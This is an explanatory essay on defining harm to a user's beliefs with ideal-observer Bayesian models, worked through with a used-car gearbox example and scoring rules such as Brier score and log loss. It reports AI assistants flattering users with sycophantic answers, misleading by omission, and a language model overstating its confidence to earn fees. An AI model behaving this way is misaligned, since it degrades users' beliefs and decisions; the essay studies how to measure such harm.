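# Defining harm to a user's beliefs with ideal-observer models of the user

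## What is an ideal-observer model of a user, and how could it define harm?

An ideal-observer model of a user is a mathematical description of how a person would revise their beliefs if they drew the best conclusions their evidence allows. The idea comes from the study of vision and hearing. Researchers who study AI assistants have adopted it because an assistant can make people's beliefs worse, and a model of the user offers a way to measure how much worse. The model combines what the user believed beforehand with what the assistant told them to calculate what they would believe afterwards. Researchers can then assign a penalty for inaccurate beliefs and compare the user's penalty with and without the assistant. The difference is a candidate definition of epistemic harm, meaning harm to a person's beliefs.

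Worry about this kind of harm is common. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes risks to humanity's capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. One of the unintended harms it names is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to confirm what the user already says or hopes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts ChatGPT's user base at a billion by 2026, and people ask chatbots about money, medicine and the law.

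Some definitions in this area are not quantitative. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, say that a person has offloaded a belief onto an AI system when the belief depends on the system's output, the person acts on it, and it persists. A belief can meet all three conditions and still be true, so the conditions identify a kind of dependence. Calling the result a harm also requires a standard for judging one state of belief worse than another.

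### A used car with a doubtful gearbox

Suppose a buyer is considering a used car of a type where one in five has a faulty gearbox. A mechanic has written an inspection report, which gives a warning for 80% of cars with the fault and, by mistake, for 10% of cars without it. All other cars get a "clear". The buyer has not seen the report and asks an AI assistant that has seen it.

Before the assistant answers, the buyer's credence in a fault is 0.2. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the everyday case of being 70% sure that one switched off the gas. The credence before the message is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds:

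posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A message's likelihood ratio is the probability of getting it if the car is faulty, divided by the probability of getting it if the car is sound. A credence of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. An honest "warning" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, which turns those odds into 2 to 1, a credence of 0.667. An honest "clear" has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which turns them into 1 to 18, a credence of 0.053. Counting cars gives the same answer, since the mechanic clears 76 out of 100 and 4 of those 76 have the fault.

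Now suppose the buyer has revealed how much they like the car, and the assistant is sycophantic, so it says "clear" whatever the report contains. What the buyer then believes depends on what they think the assistant is doing.

### The ideal observer in perception research

Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, explain the ideal observer with a light switch. Someone has set the switch to high or low, and the observer must guess the setting from one noisy measurement of brightness. A generative model gives the prior probability of each setting and the probability of each measurement given the setting. A loss function specifies how bad each kind of error is. The ideal observer uses the rule that minimizes the expected loss, which is the loss averaged over all settings and measurements. If every wrong guess has a loss of 1 and every right guess has a loss of 0, the rule is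 to choose the setting with the higher posterior probability, and the expected loss is the error rate.

The same loss works for the car. A buyer who hears the honest report should call the car faulty after a "warning" and sound after a "clear". That buyer is wrong about 12 cars in 100: 8 sound ones with a mistaken warning and 4 faulty ones that the mechanic passed. A buyer with no report should call every car sound, and is wrong about 20. So an ideal observer still makes mistakes, but nobody with the same evidence could expect to make fewer. (The "ideal observer" of ethics is a different figure, an all-knowing impartial judge whose approval, on some theories, settles what is good.)

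Perception researchers often use the ideal observer as a benchmark. Kersten and Mamassian's main example is Horace Barlow's work in the early 1960s. People in near-darkness performed so close to the ideal that Barlow could rule out any theory in which the retina needs more than a few photons. Kersten and Mamassian also describe a looser use, in which the ideal observer is an approximate theory of what people do. It is then optimal only relative to assumptions about where the evidence comes from, and those assumptions may be wrong.

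*The Bayesian boom* recommends the same tool for research on reasoning, and describes how researchers add human limits to the ideal observer step by step to bring its performance closer to people's. *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* objects that the method treats the environment as objective and the scientist's description of it as the correct standard for marking the subject's answers. This objection does not seem very damaging for a gearbox, because someone can open it up and look. It is more serious when a user asks about something that nobody can check.

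### What the user assumes about the source

The ratio of 0.22 for "clear" describes the mechanic's report, but the buyer hears from the assistant. The buyer needs the probability that the assistant would say "clear" if there is a fault, divided by the probability that it would say "clear" if there isn't. Both probabilities depend on the assistant's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose a message given what it knows and what the user has said. A model of the user therefore has to include the user's own model of the source, in this case the assistant.

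Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, show how an observer can go wrong by ignoring how a source chooses what to say. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. If the contestant conditions only on the fact that the car is not behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 seem equally likely to hide it. But the host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, and could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. If he chooses at random when he can, the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of door 2, so the contestant should switch. Learning that a source said something can therefore give an observer more information than learning only that it is true. Grünwald and Halpern prove that an observer can ignore the source's protocol only if the chance of being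 told the statement is the same in every possible world where it is true, and they show that this rarely holds. Their puzzles also involve only sources that never say anything false, unlike the assistant in the car example.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot's user with two probability rules. One describes how the chatbot selects its replies, and the other describes how the user thinks it does. The user updates with the second rule. The naive user assumes the chatbot is impartial. The informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but is unsure how often, and infers both the rate and the fact in question from the conversation. More generally, a naive user treats an assistant's messages as impartial reports, while an informed user accounts for the policies the assistant has or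 might have.

For the car, the cases come out like this:

| What the buyer hears | What the buyer assumes about the assistant | Credence in a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.2 |
| "Warning" | It passes on the report | 0.667 |
| "Clear" | It passes on the report | 0.053 |
| "Clear" | It always says "clear" | 0.2 |
| "Clear" | Even chance of either policy | 0.136 |

A buyer who knows that the assistant always says "clear" gives the message a likelihood ratio of 1 and stays at 0.2. The buyer in the last row gives it a ratio of 0.6/0.95, about 0.63. This buyer's credence that the assistant is sycophantic also rises from 0.5 to 0.57, since a sycophantic assistant would say "clear".

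The naive buyer calculates correctly but starts from one false assumption about the source. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the same explanation for how a rational Bayesian can be misled: the user assumes that the AI draws its examples from the world, when it draws them from the user's own hypothesis. Other papers model the naive assumption slightly differently. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) models a listener who takes every stated fact to be true with some fixed high probability. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that select a few true facts about a case for a human to consider. Its naive user learns the facts but ignores how they were selected, while its "sophisticated"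 user, who corresponds to the informed user in the car example, also considers why the algorithm showed these facts and not others.

That version matters because an assistant can mislead a buyer without lying. For example, it might pass on every "clear" but stay silent after a "warning". A buyer who knows this policy treats the silence as a warning and moves from 0.2 to 0.667, while a buyer who ignores the silence stays at 0.2.

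Experiments give mixed evidence about which of the two a real user is more like. Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover the rule behind a set of three numbers while a chatbot supplied more examples. With an unmodified chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples ignored the person's guess. The better sign of naivety is that the unmodified chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. The low discovery rate does not show naivety by itself, because even an informed user learns little from examples that echo their own guess.

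Conlon and Schwardmann ran a larger experiment, with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. Their chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the way the participant was leaning. Chatting with it nevertheless brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. This effect weakened when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic. They interpret this as people allowing for the usual amount of flattery but not for extra flattery, which would make a typical user partly informed. The participants were making choices, though, so their credences have to be inferred. A user can also correct for slant only if the message still varies with the facts, so they can't recover any information from an assistant that always says "clear".

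### The template and its four free choices

With a user model and a loss in hand, the definition is short:

harm = expected loss of the user's credence under the assistant's policy − expected loss under a baseline

Guo and Spiess come closest to this in published work. They write expected loss as a function of the type of user and the algorithm's policy, and look for the policy that minimizes it. They assume that the algorithm's designer and the user want the same thing, so they don't need a definition of harm, but subtracting a baseline from the expected loss gives one.

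The subtraction has a precedent in general theories of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses the "counterfactual comparative" account, on which a decision harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off without it, to define expected harm relative to a default decision. That measure is never negative, whereas the template can give negative values, which represent benefits.

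The score is given to the assistant's policy, averaged over all the cars, because scoring each message separately would penalize honesty. An honest assistant passes on the mechanic's 12 mistakes in 100, and each one moves the buyer away from the truth, so message-by-message scoring would count each one as harm by the assistant. The drawback of averaging is that gains and losses cancel. When the sycophantic assistant says "clear" to naive buyers, those with sound cars end up nearer the truth than they started, and those with faulty cars end up further away.

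The template leaves four things open: the user model, the loss, the baseline and the standard of truth. None of them is a detail.

The same always-"clear" policy leaves a naive buyer at 0.053 and an informed one at 0.2, so the harm can differ even when the assistant behaves identically. Guo and Spiess prove that a policy that is optimal for informed users can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. Chandra and colleagues defend the ideal Bayesian as an upper bound on how robust people can be, because if a chatbot misleads even this user, it is unsurprising if it misleads others. But a chatbot's safety for an ideal observer is little evidence that it is safe for people who do not update by Bayes' rule at all.

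The error rate is a poor choice of loss for the car example. The naive buyer with a sycophantic assistant judges every car to be sound and is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a buyer who hears nothing. The harm relative to silence is therefore zero, even though the buyer is now far too confident in the gearbox. A loss can capture this overconfidence if it depends on the credence itself, as a scoring rule does, or if it comes from a decision with higher stakes. Chandra and colleagues in effect use a threshold, counting the conversations in which the user becomes at least 99% confident of something false.

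One could also measure only how far beliefs move, without comparing them with the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues test an earlier measure of this type, called deceptive regret, and object that it cannot separate updates toward the truth from updates away from it. In the car example, an honest "warning" moves the buyer by 0.467 and a false "clear" moves a naive buyer by only 0.147, so the honest message would count as about three times as deceptive. Abdulhai and colleagues' own measure, belief misalignment, compares the listener's beliefs with the truth.

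In the car example, the sycophantic assistant counts as harmful once the baseline is an honest report instead of silence. The error rate with the honest report was 12%, so the harm is 0.08. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) uses a no-AI benchmark, in which the user gathers information starting from their original prior. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, use both kinds of comparison. In their setting, an AI agent states how confident it is that it can do a task, and the user decides whether to hand the task over. The agent earns a fee whenever the user does. They gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, and it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. An honest agent would have made the user better off than no agent, and the paper measures losses as a share of this gain. A naive user lost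 68% of it because of the model's reporting. An informed user would still have suffered 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information.

The standard of truth is the easiest choice to overlook. Expected loss is an average, so it depends on which probabilities are used. In the car example, the buyer's prior of 0.2 is also the real rate of faults. If only 3% of this dealer's cars had the fault, the sycophantic "clear" would still move the naive buyer from 0.2 to 0.053, which is closer to the real rate. With the squared gap between credence and truth as the loss, an average over the dealer's actual cars then shows a benefit, while an average that uses the buyer's own prior shows a harm. Arghal and colleagues found something similar when they let the user's beliefs about the agents differ from the facts. If every agent was motivated by its fee but more than 73% of them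 were highly able, naive users did better than sophisticated ones, whose mistaken priors made them too sceptical. Abdulhai and colleagues know the truth because they use simulated conversations, such as one in which a seller describes a house whose features the researchers have fixed in advance. For a real user's question about a diagnosis or an investment, whoever calculates the harm has to supply the probabilities, and any mistake in them affects the result.

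## Can harm be measured as distance from the truth?

The error rate failed as a loss because it ignores how confident the buyer is. An obvious fix is to measure how far the buyer's credence is from the truth, which counts as 1 if the car has the fault and 0 if it doesn't. There are several ways to measure that distance, and at least one rewards an assistant for making users overconfident.

### The Brier score and log loss

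The Brier score is the squared gap between credence and truth. A buyer who hears nothing has a credence of 0.2 in a fault, so their score is 0.64 if the car is faulty and 0.04 if it is sound. One car in five is faulty, so the expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.160. With the honest report, the buyer's credence is 0.667 for 24 cars in 100 and 0.053 for the other 76, and the expected score falls to 0.091. A naive buyer whose sycophantic assistant says "clear" about every car always has a credence of 0.053, which is nearly right for the sound cars but badly wrong for the faulty ones, and the expected score is 0.182. The harm from flattery is therefore 0.022 relative to silence and about 0.09 relative to an honest report. The error rate showed no harm relative to silence.

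The squaring is essential. Write q for the true probability of a fault and c for the credence. Then

expected Brier score = q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)²

*Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasters, uses this result to prove that the best credence is the true probability. The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows q, and (c − q)² is the penalty for holding any other credence c. For the flattered buyer, that penalty is (0.053 − 0.2)² = 0.022, which equals the harm relative to silence because the buyer's prior was the real rate of faults.

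A penalty is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only at the true probability. Lewis and Fallis (2021), in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, give the usual reason for wanting this property. Without it, people could change their credences with no new evidence and, by their own estimate, expect to be less inaccurate. A definition of harm that uses an improper loss has a similar weakness, since an assistant could improve a user's score by moving them away from the right credence.

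Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the credence that a person gave to whatever turned out to be true. It is also strictly proper. For the car, its expected value is 0.500 under silence, 0.309 with the honest report and 0.632 for the flattered buyer. The gap between 0.632 and 0.500 has a name. Take the expected log loss of someone who holds credence c and subtract that of someone who holds the true probability q:

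[−q ln c − (1 − q) ln(1 − c)] − [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]

= q ln(q/c) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − c))

The last line is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the buyer's. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) also describes it as the expected additional loss from quoting one distribution when the data follow another. With q = 0.2 and c = 0.053, the two terms are 0.267 and −0.135, so the harm relative to silence is 0.132 nats, the unit of log loss for natural logarithms. The order of the distributions matters, because swapping them gives 0.090, which is not anyone's expected loss in the example.

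The Brier score and log loss differ most over confident mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a 0.99 credence in a falsehood. The Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log loss is 4.6 and would grow without limit as the credence approached 1. If an assistant made one user in a million completely certain of a falsehood, its expected log loss would be infinite. This makes log loss awkward for averaging survey answers, since people do say "100%". But it fits the ideal observer quite well, because Bayes' rule can never raise a credence that has reached 0.

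Both scores also make harm easier to estimate, even though nobody knows the true probability of a fault in each car. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, prove that over many cases, the difference between two sets of forecasts in average score converges to the difference in their average distance from the true probabilities, measured by squared error or KL divergence. So an auditor could estimate the harm using only buyers' credences before and after the assistant's message and later records of which gearboxes were faulty.

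### Belief misalignment

Belief misalignment, the measure that Abdulhai and colleagues propose for dialogue with language models, is a distance of this general type. It divides the state of the world into yes-or-no features. Their house-selling task has five: whether the house is big, whether it has a garage, a basement and a backyard, and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. Write φᵢ for the truth about feature i, as 0 or 1, and bᵢ for the listener's belief about it. If the speaker has made n statements,

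belief misalignment = (1/n) × (Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ after| − Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ before|)

A positive value means the listener ended up further from the truth. A language model reads the dialogue and estimates what the listener believes about each feature. In one example, a seller answers truthfully for three turns, and the buyer goes from being wrong about two features to being wrong about none. The score is (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67. Deceptive regret, the older measure that adds up belief changes in any direction, is 2 for the same conversation, near the top of its usual range.

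To validate the measure, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 dialogues, 15 from each of four tasks, for deception on a five-point scale. Belief misalignment correlated with these ratings at 0.788, followed by deceptive regret at 0.738. Three other measures, in which a language model judges the speaker's statements directly, had correlations between 0.584 and 0.672.

The lead over deceptive regret is small. If each dialogue counts as one data point, a 95% confidence interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. It is a little odd that a measure that ignores the truth did nearly as well as one based on it. The raters also judged how deceptive the speaker was rather than how much worse the listener's beliefs became, and a clumsy speaker can do a lot of damage to those beliefs without seeming deceptive.

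A measure based on the listener's beliefs should be able to detect misleading omissions, and Abdulhai and colleagues offer an example. A charity worker says nothing false but keeps the conversation away from the charity's weaknesses. The count of deceptive statements is 0, while belief misalignment is 0.25. But the individual beliefs don't strongly support the reading that the measure detected the omissions. According to the language model that inferred the donor's beliefs, the donor already held false beliefs about the charity's staff and past work before the worker spoke. Two beliefs went wrong during the conversation. The donor came to believe that the charity was new and had high overheads, and stopped believing that its next project was a community kitchen in Kenya, even though the conversation was almost entirely about that project. Both changes look like mistakes by the language model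 that happened to produce the expected total.

The measured harm also depends on which features are included. Suppose a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. The measure will show that the buyer was misled only if bedrooms are among the features. A lie can also help, for example if a seller calls a small house big and the buyer correctly concludes that it has plenty of bedrooms. Abdulhai and colleagues describe both cases but left correlated features out of their experiments because human raters would have found them hard to judge reliably.

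### Why plain distance rewards overconfidence

The formula for belief misalignment uses the plain gap between belief and truth, without squaring it. Lai and colleagues show that this penalty is not proper. If the true probability is q, the expected distance is

q(1 − c) + (1 − q)c = q + (1 − 2q)c

The expected distance is linear in c, so it is lowest at a credence of 0 when q is below one half and at a credence of 1 when q is above one half. In the car example q = 0.2, so anything that lowers the buyer's credence in a fault looks like an improvement. When the sycophantic assistant tells the naive buyer "clear", the expected distance falls to 0.23, from 0.32 under silence, and the flattery counts as a benefit.

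The table compares the three measures. Its last row adds an assistant that has read the report and exaggerates it, saying "definitely faulty" or "definitely sound" to a buyer who believes every word.

| What happens | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.32 |
| Honest report | 0.091 | 0.309 | 0.18 |
| Naive buyer always hears "clear" | 0.182 | 0.632 | 0.23 |
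| Exaggerated report | 0.120 | infinite | 0.12 |

Exaggeration does better than honesty on expected distance from the truth, even though it leaves 12 buyers in 100 certain of something false. The honest report does better on both proper scores.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* has an example with three claims, exactly one of which must be true. Someone who gives each claim a credence of 1/3 is at a total distance of 4/3 from the truth, whichever claim is true, while someone who gives each a credence of 0 is at a distance of only 1. So on this measure, a person could move closer to the truth by rejecting all three claims.

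This flaw matters little in the experiments that Abdulhai and colleagues ran, because their speaker knows the facts. In any one conversation q is then 0 or 1, and the straight line slopes toward the truth, so the speaker scores best by leading the listener to the truth. A seller who knows that a gearbox is faulty and says "clear" moves the naive buyer from a distance of 0.8 to one of 0.95, and the measure correctly shows harm. Averaged over all cars, a knowing seller who always says "clear" scores worse than a truthful seller but still better than one who says nothing, because each of four buyers gains as much as the fifth loses.

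Another reason the problem doesn't show up in their data is that they ask the language model for a single integer as its guess, and the beliefs in their examples are all zeros and ones. For those values the gap and its square are the same. But integers can't record degrees of confidence, so a buyer who moved from 0.2 to 0.053 would probably count as believing "no fault" before and after.

When an assistant is unsure of the answer, as it would be on many questions about health or money, using belief misalignment as its training penalty would give it a reason to overstate whichever answer was more likely. A simple remedy is to collect the user's beliefs as probabilities and square their distances from the truth.

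### Bad advice and bad luck

A proper score can still be misleading for a single conversation. When an honest assistant passes on a mistaken "clear" from the mechanic, the realised Brier score, which uses the actual state of the car, worsens from 0.64 to 0.90. But the expected score across all 76 cars with a "clear" is better for buyers who hear the message (0.050) than for buyers who don't (0.072).

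The sycophantic assistant leaves the naive owner of a faulty car with the same realised score as the honest assistant does, 0.90, so nobody could tell the two assistants apart by looking at that one buyer. But the sycophantic assistant leaves 20 buyers in 100 in this position, compared with 4 in 100 for the honest one.

Lewis and Fallis give a similar case without an assistant. Someone doesn't know whether a coin is fair or biased, tosses it five times and gets five heads. Updating on this result lowers their expected inaccuracy but raises their actual inaccuracy if the coin is fair. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that updating by Bayes' rule minimizes expected inaccuracy for every strictly proper measure, but their result applies only to expected inaccuracy, calculated with the person's own prior.

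### When ruling out a falsehood makes the score worse

Lewis and Fallis also have a more awkward objection, which they first raised in 2016. In their 2021 version, Tom has committed a murder, and a detective who knows that the culprit is Tom, Dick or Harry has credences of 1/7 for Tom and 3/7 each for Dick and Harry. The detective then gets evidence that rules out Harry and has no bearing on the other two. By Bayes' rule, the credences become 1/4 for Tom and 3/4 for Dick.

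This apparent progress makes the Brier score worse. With several hypotheses, the score is the sum of the squared gaps for all of them, and it rises from (6/7)² + (3/7)² + (3/7)² = 1.102 to (3/4)² + (3/4)² = 1.125. If an assistant had supplied Harry's alibi, the realised score would count this true and relevant information as a small harm.

The same problem arises in longer investigations. Suppose there are ten false hypotheses, each initially three times as credible as the true one, and evidence eliminates them one by one. The Brier score rises from 1.03 at the start to 1.10 when two false hypotheses remain and 1.13 when one remains, then drops to 0 when the last is eliminated. An assistant that helped a user exclude ten wrong diagnoses this way would seem to do harm at every step except the last.

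One answer is that the detective was unlucky, like the person with the coin. If the credences were reasonable, Dick was three times as likely as Tom to be the murderer, and if Dick had done it, the score would have improved from 0.531 to 0.125. Averaged over Tom and Dick, the expected score falls from 0.673 to 0.375. This answer seems good enough for a definition of harm that uses expected loss and has the right probabilities. It helps less when an evaluator knows that Tom did it and is scoring a user who thinks Tom unlikely.

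Lewis and Fallis don't accept it in any case, because the coin tosses really did favour a false hypothesis, whereas Harry's alibi is infallible and is no evidence about whether Tom or Dick is guilty. They also argue that an expected score is only as good as the actual scores it is calculated from. A Brier score that gave full weight to whether squirrels eat nuts and a millionth of that weight to everything else would be strictly proper, but a hopeless measure of someone's overall accuracy.

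Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, replies that eliminating a falsehood can make beliefs worse, because some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others. His example uses three abstract claims, but it also works with a car whose gearbox, brakes and engine are all sound. A buyer has a credence of 0.8 that only the gearbox is bad, and 0.19 that the gearbox is fine but the brakes and engine are both bad. The buyer then learns, correctly, that the gearbox is fine. The buyer's credence that the brakes are sound falls from 0.81 to 0.03, as does their credence that the engine is sound. Dunn calls this "a bad trade", which seems right.

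His remedy is to score individual claims with a proper score and give more weight to the ones that matter to the person or to whoever is doing the scoring. In his example, a forecaster's credence in rain and credence in wind both rise from 0.4 to 0.57, and the evening turns out to be rainy and windy. If rain and wind are what count, the forecast has improved. But the forecaster has also become more confident that only one of them will occur, and if that was the important question, the forecast has got worse. On this view, how much an assistant harms a user's beliefs depends partly on what the user wanted to know.

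Closeness to the truth can't rank the false answers in the murder case, since Dick is no closer to being the murderer than Harry is. For such cases, Dunn argues that putting a lot of credence in one falsehood is worse than spreading it over several. Lewis and Fallis grant this for the sake of argument, and agree that a move from 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 to 1/7, 6/7, 0 would be a clear loss. But the detective's credence in Tom, the murderer, also rose, and they object that the Brier score gives this too little weight.

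Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, questions how the objection measures the effect of evidence. Lewis and Fallis compare ratios, and the alibi multiplies the credences in Tom and Dick both by 1.75. If one compares differences instead, the credence in the truth (Tom) rises by 0.11 and the credence in the falsehood (Dick) rises by 0.32, three times as much. Park proves that the Brier score never gets worse when the credence in the truth rises by at least as much as the credence in every other hypothesis.

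Park also argues that the Brier score should be sensitive to how specific the truth is. Suppose that someone drew a heart from a pack of cards and that your lottery ticket is a winner, but you learn only that the card isn't black. If the ticket had a 1 in 2 chance, your Brier score improves from 1.09 to 0.88. If it had a 1 in 100 chance, your score worsens from 1.37 to 1.49, because most of the credence goes to false alternatives. This is a reasonable defence of the Brier score as one notion of accuracy, but it doesn't remove the difficulty for a measure of harm. Bayes' rule preserves the ratios between the credences in the remaining possibilities, so an ideal observer who correctly rules out a possibility will sometimes get a worse score. Park's principle only explains when this happens.

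Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, restate the objection with cases from the history of science. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 ruled out the idea that the Earth moves through a stationary ether. Before the experiment, a physicist might have had a credence of 0.04 in the truth, that there is no ether, and 0.48 in each of two rival ether theories. Afterward, their Brier score would have risen from 1.38 to 1.69. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson find "epistemic mishap" a very strange description of what happened to the physicist.

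This can happen even when the person already has a fairly high credence in the truth. In another of their cases, a scientist in 1999 has a credence of 0.45 that autism has environmental causes other than the MMR vaccine, which Lewis and colleagues take to be true. The scientist's credence is 0.5 that it has no environmental causes and 0.05 that the vaccine is a cause. When studies rule out the vaccine, the score goes from 0.555 to 0.562. The change is tiny but in the wrong direction, and we would hope an assistant corrects false beliefs about vaccines. Dunn's weights fix some of the historical cases but not others. They work for Ignaz Semmelweis's discovery that hand-washing prevents childbed fever, because his theory was false but closer to the truth than the one it replaced. They fail for Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light in water, which moved credence from Newton's particle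 theory to Huygens's wave theory, because the two were about equally far from the truth.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that either the Brier score does not measure accuracy or accuracy is not all that matters in a belief. They mention in a footnote that log loss avoids the counterexamples. The detective's log loss falls from 1.95 to 1.39, because it depends only on the credence in Tom. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) describes log loss as essentially the only proper score with this property when there are more than two possibilities. Lewis and Fallis's one objection is that log loss can't be used to prove that credences should obey the laws of probability. An ideal-observer model already assumes that they do, so the objection doesn't rule out using log loss in a definition of harm.

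Log loss does have trouble with Dunn's example. When the buyer learns that the gearbox is fine, their credence in the full truth about the car rises from 0.003 to 0.017, so log loss improves from 5.7 to 4.1 even though the buyer becomes almost sure that good brakes are bad. Scoring the gearbox, brakes and engine separately and adding the scores gives the more sensible answer that the loss rises, from 2.0 to 6.8. But Lewis and Fallis show that adding log loss over separate claims makes it vulnerable to elimination cases again. If someone starts with credence 1/13 in the truth and 6/13 in each of two falsehoods, and then rules out one of the falsehoods, their total loss rises from 3.80 to 3.89.

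## Can harm be measured by the decisions a belief leads to?

If some claims matter more to a user than others, as Dunn argues, the user's decisions are a natural guide to which ones. A car buyer cares about the gearbox because they are about to spend money. If an assistant gives them a worse credence about the gearbox but they make the same purchase, it has arguably not harmed them. On this view, the loss in the definition of harm should be the payoff that a user misses by acting on the credence.

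### The car with prices attached

Suppose buying a sound car is worth +1,000 to the buyer, buying a faulty one is worth −3,000, and walking away is worth 0. A buyer who believes with probability c that the car is faulty expects to gain 1,000(1 − c) − 3,000c from buying it, which is positive only if c is below 0.25.

A buyer who hears nothing has a credence of 0.2 that a car is faulty, so they buy every car and gain 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 200 on average. A buyer who hears the honest report buys only the 76 cars in 100 that it clears. Four of those are faulty, so the buyer gains (72,000 − 12,000)/100 = 600 on average. The naive buyer who always hears "clear" buys every car and gains 200 on average.

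The buyer was going to buy the car anyway, so by this measure the sycophantic assistant does no harm relative to silence, even though it worsened the buyer's Brier score and log loss.

The result changes if a faulty gearbox is more expensive. When a faulty car is worth −9,000, buying makes sense only if the buyer's credence that the car is faulty is below 0.1. A buyer who hears nothing now buys no cars and gains 0. A buyer who gets the honest report still gains (72,000 − 36,000)/100 = 360 on average. The flattered buyer still buys every car and loses 1,000 on average.

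| What happens | Faulty car worth −3,000 | Faulty car worth −9,000 | Faulty car worth −20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest report | 600 | 360 | 0 |
| Naive buyer always hears "clear" | 200 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Informed buyer always hears "clear" | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated report, fully believed | 600 | 360 | −80 |

In the last column the threshold is 0.048, just under the credence of 0.053 that an honest "clear" produces. Even the flattered buyer decides not to buy, and only the buyer whose assistant exaggerated "clear" to "definitely sound" loses money. At the lower stakes the same exaggeration costs the buyer nothing. A measure based on one decision can only detect errors that push a credence across that decision's threshold.

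### What a message is worth

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could get by using it as well as possible. In terms of payoffs,

v(S) = best expected payoff with signal S − best expected payoff without it

The mechanic's report is worth 600 − 200 = 400 at the original prices, 360 if a faulty car is worth −9,000, and nothing if a faulty car is worth −20,000. The loss can also be a scoring rule. With the Brier score, the report is worth 0.160 − 0.091 = 0.069. With log loss, the value of a signal is its mutual information with the fact, which is 0.191 nats for the report.

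Users usually know something already, so Amin and colleagues also define a marginal value. If H is what the human knows and A is the AI's signal,

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

An assistant that repeats a report the buyer has read has a marginal value of zero. Suppose it instead passes on a report from a second, equally reliable mechanic whose mistakes are independent of the first's. At the original prices, a buyer with both reports should buy only if both are "clear", and gains 624 on average. The second report would be worth 400 on its own, but it adds only 24 when the buyer already has the first.

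Signals can also be worth more together than separately. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. One alarm raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, while two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires a fairly confident diagnosis, neither signal has any value alone, but the AI's signal is very valuable to someone who already has the doctor's. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be any number from zero upward, so testing an assistant on its own may be a poor way to measure how much it helps people.

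A marginal value is hard to calculate because H is in the user's head. For repeated decisions, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) avoids this problem by using the decisions people already make as the signal H. It then calculates how much payoff a further signal could add.

### Why a well-informed Bayesian cannot expect to lose

Neither the value nor the marginal value can be negative for a Bayesian with the right prior and a correct model of the source. The short explanation is that such a person could always ignore the message. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through it step by step. Let P(s) be the probability of message s, and let E[u(a) | s] be the expected payoff of action a after that message. Then

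deciding after the message: Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[u(a) | s]

deciding before the message: maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × E[u(a) | s]

Someone who waits for the message can choose the best action for each one, so they do at least as well after every message, and therefore on average, as someone who must choose a single action beforehand. They do strictly better on average unless one action is best for every message. The same argument applies to the marginal value for each thing the user might already know, so the average over those cases can't be negative either.

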